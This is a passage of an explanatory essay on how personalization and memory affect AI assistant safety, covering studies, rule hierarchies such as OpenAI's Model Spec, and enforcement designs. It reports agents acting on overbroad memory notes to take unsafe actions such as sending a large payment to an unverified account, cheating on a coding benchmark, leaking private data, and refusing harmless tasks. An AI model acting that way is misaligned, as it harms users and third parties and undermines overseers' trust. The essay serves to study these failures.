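| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

These two models already refused nearly all the harmful tasks, so most of the new refusals were of harmless tasks. The extra effect of the mental health sentence was usually modest and not always statistically significant. The added caution was also not robust, since DeepSeek refused nothing, with or without a biography, when Yildirim added a standard prompt designed to suppress refusals.

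The two studies may disagree because the personal information they used differed in its relevance to the request. A user's liking for films doesn't suggest an innocent reason for a harmful task, but the memory systems in PS-Bench retrieved whatever seemed related to the request, which could suggest one. PS-Bench found little effect when the memories were unrelated. Differences between models are a less likely explanation and can't fully account for the disagreement, because both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2.

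The studies also presented personal information differently. PS-Bench told the model to reply in a natural, spoken tone and to use memories where appropriate. In the agent study, the user's message opened with "About me" before giving the task, which may have been unusual enough to make a model more cautious. Yildirim suggests other possibilities, such as safety filters that react to particular words or a biography that distracts from the instructions. Distraction could lower the harm score without making an agent safer, because the score depends on finishing the task. Agents also scored lower on many harmless tasks.

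A direct test would give the same models the same requests with relevant memories, irrelevant memories or a biography, all in the same format. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to expect that personal context can make a model more or less likely to help with harmful requests, depending on what the context contains.

### Newer models and longer histories

More recent models can still apply a memory where it doesn't belong. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues studied a preference any personalized assistant might learn, a dislike of being interrupted. An agent doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked the user for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the agent that note in a new session with much higher stakes.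 In one case, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With a note, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. Notes from coding tasks were about as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding. The agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without bothering the user.

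Part of the problem was how the agents wrote the notes. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. One note turned a remark made during a single chore into a standing instruction to "just proceed" with actions such as deletions. But agents given the original conversation instead of a note still took unsafe actions 10–60% of the time.

This case is closer to the additive reward, since a personal preference overrode a precaution that should apply to everyone, although no reward changed. It isn't intent legitimation, because the user's request was legitimate and the agent failed to check it. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the failure. In another of their experiments, notes from legitimate repairs to software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Claude Fable 5's rate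 only from 18% to 19%. So greater capability doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

Risk can also grow as an assistant accumulates memories. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) tested office assistants by asking the same questions after progressively longer histories of ordinary work. As the histories grew, the assistants more often leaked private information or made commitments they had no authority to make. For instance, an assistant at a medical practice might use one patient's records when replying to another. Unlike the failures in PS-Bench, these don't involve a harmful request. The study counted a violation only if the response with memory was unsafe and the matching response without memory was safe. This leaves out any cases in which memory prevented a mistake, so the rise in violations with longer histories is better evidence that memory adds risk than the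 comparison with no memory.

### Stricter rules for one user

Personalization can also tighten safety. A film that is fine for most people may be a bad choice for someone with a phobia or a history of trauma, and a rule that is the same for everyone can't take that into account. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, built a test from real requests for film recommendations on Reddit. A language model read each conversation and inferred one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore. The researchers then calculated each film's risk for that user:

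risk = the larger of (weighted average severity ÷ 3) and (trigger)

The severity ratings come from a parents' guide that grades violence, frightening scenes and three other categories from 0 to 3. The weights depend on the user's sensitivity. The trigger is 1 if the film contains a specific thing the user needs to avoid, such as needles or the death of an animal, and 0 otherwise. A film counts as unsafe if its risk is 0.66 or above. For example, if a user's sensitivity depends equally on violence and frightening scenes, a film graded 2 for violence and 3 for frightening scenes has a risk of 0.83 and is unsafe for that user. A film with low severity ratings still has a risk of 1 if it shows a needle and the user needs to avoid needles.

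By this measure, 35% of GPT-5.2's top five recommendations were unsafe for the user. Hao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, first on examples of safe recommendations and then by reinforcement learning, with penalties for films that were unsafe for the particular user. Of its top five recommendations, 1.2% were unsafe. Its top ten included 11.1% of the films that people on Reddit had suggested, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2, so the added safety came with some loss of relevance.

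The penalty for the same film depended on the user, so this was a test of a personalized reward, and it made the policy safer. But the researchers calculated the penalty from content ratings rather than learning it from people's choices. The ratings are also imperfect. When people checked 50 test cases, they judged that the films the system had kept as suitable respected the user's needs only 74% of the time. The trained models' recommendations did better, and for two versions human raters found fewer than 0.5% unsafe.

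This kind of protection requires sensitive data, including trauma, phobias and a history of self-harm, which the system infers from conversations where the user may never have stated them. In the human check, the inferred sensitivity fitted the user 93.3% of the time. A wrong inference could expose someone to what they need to avoid, or attach a false and stigmatizing label to them.

A sensitive fact stored for one purpose can also affect other answers. The sentence about a mental health condition made Claude Opus 4.5 refuse more harmless tasks, and in PS-Bench the bereaved user's memories led to the largest increase in harmful responses. Cai and colleagues recommend storing as little personal information as possible and limiting how long a system keeps it. For example, a film recommender can store a user's preference for no scenes with needles without storing the reason.

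## Setting limits on what each user may change

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing control over a model's behaviour among three parties, before ChatGPT adapted to individual users. The company that makes the model would have to block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence, for every user. That company, or another that builds an application on the model, could add its own rules, and users would decide the rest.

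No one can undo a rule made at a higher level. If the model's maker forbids advice on making bombs, neither an application nor a user can allow it. Rules can also require something. A company could, for example, require its model to present several viewpoints when anyone asks whether cannabis should be legal.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) expect companies to set different limits under the revised proposal in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. One company might let users steer a model toward far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions.

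This scheme settles who decides but not what they should decide, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they left open which rules belong at which level. Gârbacea sorts by behaviour instead:

| Treatment | Behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personalize freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | Mainly affects the user |
| Personalize with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations | Could reinforce harmful patterns |
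| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | Affects other people |

The two schemes can conflict, for example over factual accuracy. Most false statements are legal, so the 2023 proposal would usually leave accuracy up to the company, while Gârbacea would not let anyone change it.

Gârbacea argues for personalization because a user who differs from the majority on formality, detail and tone is poorly served on all three at once by a reward pooled across users. This is plausible for style, but information about individuals has so far done little to improve predictions of real users' choices.

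Critics object that nobody can audit a system that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea replies that a system can adapt its style while keeping the same commitments on accuracy and safety. That is right in principle, but an auditor would have to check that the shared rules survive each user's personalization. If an auditor tests the versions given to 300 randomly chosen users and finds no violations, the share of versions that break the rules is probably below 1%. In a service with 100 million users, close to a million people could still have a version that breaks them. The audit would also go out of date as the system learned from new feedback.

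Another objection is that a model with a detailed profile of someone can exploit that person's weaknesses. Gârbacea answers that a shared model also manipulates people, by pushing everyone toward the same norms, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. But that is a different kind of harm, because a shared model can't work out which argument is most likely to sway a particular lonely person.

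### Three hard cases

Gârbacea's paper argues for these limits without testing them. Three requests show where the sorting gets difficult.

Suppose a Muslim user who takes insulin asks how to fast during Ramadan. The risk of dangerously low blood sugar is a fact, so the system must state it as accurately as it would for anyone. It can adapt the rest of the answer, for instance by mentioning that Islamic teaching exempts people who are ill. But Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things users may freely change. If the system has learned that this user likes religious encouragement, it could write four warm paragraphs about fasting and put the risk in half a sentence at the end. Every statement would be true, so a restriction on false statements would not prevent this. The system needs a requirement, in Kirk and colleagues' sense, that the answer state the risk clearly and early.

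If a student asks for a speech in favour of rent control that leaves out the other side, Gârbacea would treat the topic as value-laden and allow the speech with safeguards, such as telling the user that it is one-sided. A company rule that required several viewpoints on every contentious topic would make the assistant useless for debate practice. But the student might only ask whether rent control works, and get a one-sided answer because the system has inferred the student's politics. Sorting by topic can't separate these two cases, because the topic is the same. The limit should depend on whether the user asked for a one-sided answer. Distinguishing effects on the user from effects on others doesn't help much either, because a speech is meant to influence other people.

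The last user asks never to be contradicted. This looks like a preference about tone, and the system can partly respect it by leaving out unrequested opinions and lectures. But if the user then plans to take two medicines that are dangerous together, following the instruction means withholding safety-critical information. Gârbacea's rule requires the correction, but her stated reason doesn't fully justify it, because the person at risk is the user and not a third party. The table in her paper covers only content that harms third parties, while the text beside it adds harm to users. A better reason is that people who waive all corrections can't know what they are giving up, since few people who ask for an agreeable assistant are thinking about drug interactions.

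### What OpenAI lets users change

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, covers how a shared model should treat instructions, memories and other context. It therefore concerns personalization through context rather than personalized rewards.

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' instructions. Guidelines rank lowest, and are defaults that a user can change implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. A user's history can also lift a guideline. Other defaults change only if someone explicitly asks. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that personalization in its own products, including ChatGPT, would never override anything ranked above a guideline.

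Under these rules, an explicit request can change more than an inference from someone's history can, a distinction that is necessary in the rent control case.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how the model should use memories and past conversations to understand what a person wants. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style so that models can follow users' preferences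 more closely, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version of the Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The Model Spec is also a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

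### Four ways to enforce a limit

Writing a rule down doesn't make a personalized system follow it. Developers could enforce a limit at four points, and none of the closest tests measures the design itself in a chatbot with personalized rewards:

| Design | Where it acts | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared constraint first | Before the personalized reward ranks the answers | A film recommender trained with penalties for films unsafe for the user |
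| Cap on user weights | Inside the personalized reward | PReF's penalty on large weights, which was meant to stabilize training |
| Separate safety filter | On the finished answer | PS-Bench's reminder not to let memories justify an unsafe request |
| Withholding the profile | Before the policy reads the question | Meta's comparison of answers with and without a profile |

The system first discards every candidate answer whose safety score is below a fixed minimum shared by all users, then uses the personalized reward to choose among the rest. No user weight can bring back a discarded answer, whereas a large enough weight could outweigh a low safety score if safety and personal fit were added together. The safety score has to ignore the user's preferences, or they could weaken the rule indirectly. Personal information can still make the rule stricter, as it did for film viewers with phobias.

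The protection depends on the accuracy of the safety score. Suppose the score wrongly passes 1% of harmful answers, and all 16 candidates for some request are harmful. If the errors are independent, there is a 15% chance that at least one gets through, and with 64 candidates the chance is 47%. The system then returns whichever of the passed answers the personalized reward scores highest. A developer who trains the policy under a constraint needs to apply it to each user separately, because a limit of 1% harmful answers on average would allow a system to give one user in a hundred nothing but harmful answers.

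**A cap on user weights.** Here the developer limits how far any user's weights may move from the population's. This bounds the effect of personalization on every pair of answers:

largest change in the reward gap = cap × size of the difference in features

Personalization can therefore reverse the population's ranking only where the population's reward gap is smaller than that. A cap makes such reversals rarer but does not rule them out. In the earlier additive example, a harmful answer overtook a refusal once a user's weight on personal fit passed 1.33. If the population's weight is 1 and users may change it by at most 0.25, no user's weight can reach 1.33. But the harmful answer to another request might fit the user better than the refusal by 1.8 instead of 1.5. It would then lose at the population's weight and win at 1.25.

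The cap also most restricts people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalization. A user who wants extremely short answers would get moderately short ones for no safety reason. A developer could avoid this by capping only the weights that matter for safety, if the features are clear enough to identify them. And a cap doesn't correct a fault that most people share. If the population as a whole rewards flattery, the cap keeps every user's weights close to that preference.

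A separate model with no access to the user's profile can act as a safety filter, reading the finished answer and blocking it if it breaks a rule. The filter works whether the harmful answer came from a personalized reward or from memories in the context, and developers can add it without retraining anything. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT already blocked some unsafe requests.

The main drawback of a filter is that it also blocks harmless answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it would block 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. A filter without access to the user's profile also can't detect that a particular film is a bad choice for that person. For agents, the filter would need to check actions as well as text, since the agent that sent a payment to an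 unverified account caused harm through the payment itself.

The system can answer questions of fact without giving the policy the user's profile. In Meta's tests, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, so withholding the profile every time would have avoided roughly that increase on those messages. Telling a model to consider whether it needs the profile is weaker. In the PRISK tests, that instruction recovered only a small part of the missing useful options.

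Often, though, a factual answer has to use the profile to be correct. The user who asks about fasting needs an answer that takes their insulin into account. A system could give the policy the user's circumstances, such as an allergy, and withhold their opinions, such as how they voted. It would have to classify both the questions and the contents of the profile, and Meta's comparison provides no evidence on how often it would misclassify them. This design suits context personalization. The equivalent for a personalized reward is to use the population's weights for questions of fact.

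### Whose values do the limits express?

In each of these designs, someone must choose the rule, and the choice is not neutral. Kirk and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism. That limit is itself a political position, although many people would agree with it. The safety judgements can also come from a small group of people. Kirk and colleagues point to an early feedback dataset in which roughly 20 workers contributed 80% of the data.

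People also disagree about what is unsafe or offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black annotators' offensiveness ratings differed from the average by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even a small gap matters when a rule has a cut-off. A system that blocks comments with an average rating of 0.5 or more will allow one that averages 0.47 overall and 0.52 among Black annotators. Gârbacea cites research in which models mispredicted minority annotators' judgements even when they predicted the majority's well, so a safety score learned from pooled ratings may be least reliable for the people most affected.

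Ghafouri and colleagues found that some of the disagreement is noise from inconsistent annotators. This weakens the evidence for deep disagreement between groups, but it also means that judgments of harm can depend on which annotators the developer keeps. All of this evidence comes from people's ratings and models that predict them, not from personalized systems.

One reply is to keep the shared rules few and base them on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The principle justifies a rule against helping with fraud without relying on any view about how the user should live. It gives less guidance on a racist joke that one person requests and nobody else reads. Kirk and colleagues note that other traditions would set different limits, since Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas place more weight on the good of the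 community. A strict version of the principle would also let the user who never wants to be contradicted go uncorrected.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for relying on specific rules. If OpenAI trained models to obey or refuse according to its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Specific rules are narrower and easier to criticize, though OpenAI still chooses them.

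Gârbacea proposes that the public set the limits through open deliberation, with a way to challenge the result, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree. Deliberation can give the losing side a reason to accept a rule for now, even though the disagreement remains, if that side really can reopen the question. It has much less reason to accept the rule when a company consults the public but keeps the final say.

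Elected legislatures have a stronger claim to set rules that bind everyone, and the legal level in Kirk and colleagues' scheme relies on them. But legislatures are slow; Kirk and colleagues observed in 2023 that Britain had still not passed its Online Safety Bill, more than a decade after social media took off. Laws also differ by country. Where criticizing the government is a crime, a rule that models must block illegal content would require every assistant to censor that criticism. And anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without the rules.

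The objection is a good reason to keep the list of shared rules short and to justify each rule to the people it binds, but not to drop shared rules altogether. Developers who let a system give each user whatever their reward favours are also taking the position that other people's objections don't count.

### Relying on competition instead

Perhaps no one has to set the limits, because users can leave a provider that serves them badly. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this would work. In its model, several AI providers, each with its own interests in what users decide, commit to a way of conversing with users. Each user picks the provider that is best for them, talks to it and then makes a decision. The theory applies to any method of treating users differently, whether through rewards or context.

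It requires a condition called weak market alignment. Each provider's payoff must split into separate parts, one for each user's decision, and each user's payoff must be a weighted sum of those parts, with no negative weights. Suppose a patient wants a treatment that works and costs little. One provider earns money when treatments succeed, and the other earns a share of whatever patients save. The patient's payoff is then a mixture of the two providers' payoffs, although it matches neither one alone.

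If the condition holds and providers can personalize, every user does at least as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its approach alone. To prove it by contradiction, suppose a patient choosing between two providers does worse than this. Either provider could attract the patient by offering the ideal conversation, without changing its dealings with anyone else. Since neither does so in equilibrium, neither can gain from the decision the patient would then make. But the patient's payoff is a mixture of the two providers' payoffs, so the patient wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption.

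If the condition holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 in describing the user's payoff could lower the user's payoff by up to 0.1 when the providers' payoffs are described exactly.

Without personalization, the same condition isn't enough. Collina and colleagues give an example with two providers and two users who need the same information. Each provider gets 1/3 if its favoured user learns the truth and 2/3 if the other user stays uninformed and does nothing. A provider that must treat both users alike gets 2/3 by telling them nothing and 1/3 by telling them everything, so both providers stay silent. If they could personalize, each would inform its favoured user, and both users would learn the truth. Economists know a similar effect from pricing, where firms that can set a separate price for each customer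 compete harder for every one.

The guarantee disappears when the condition fails. If every provider earns money from the same overpriced drug, no mixture of their interests includes the patient's interest in avoiding it, and all of them may recommend it. In the personalized market, a new user whose interests do not match any mixture of the providers' interests has no guarantee, but existing users keep theirs. Without personalization, one newcomer can reduce an existing user's payoff, from 1 to 2/3 in the paper's example.

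Collina and colleagues checked how well the condition fits survey data from 2017 and 2021, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of several models matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the fit. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to match. The models weren't competing for users, and the test measured average errors, whereas the theorem depends on the worst ones. The researchers also assumed that a group's most common answer serves its members best.

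The theorem assumes that users recognize which provider serves them best. They may not, because in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the chatbot that flattered them and were more willing to return to it. Competition among providers could then reward flattery. Competition also protects only the people who choose a provider. Someone who wants help with fraud counts as well served when a provider supplies it, and the victim is not a customer. Competition might therefore replace some of the rules that companies now set at their own discretion, such as which political positions a model may take, but it can't replace rules that protect third parties.
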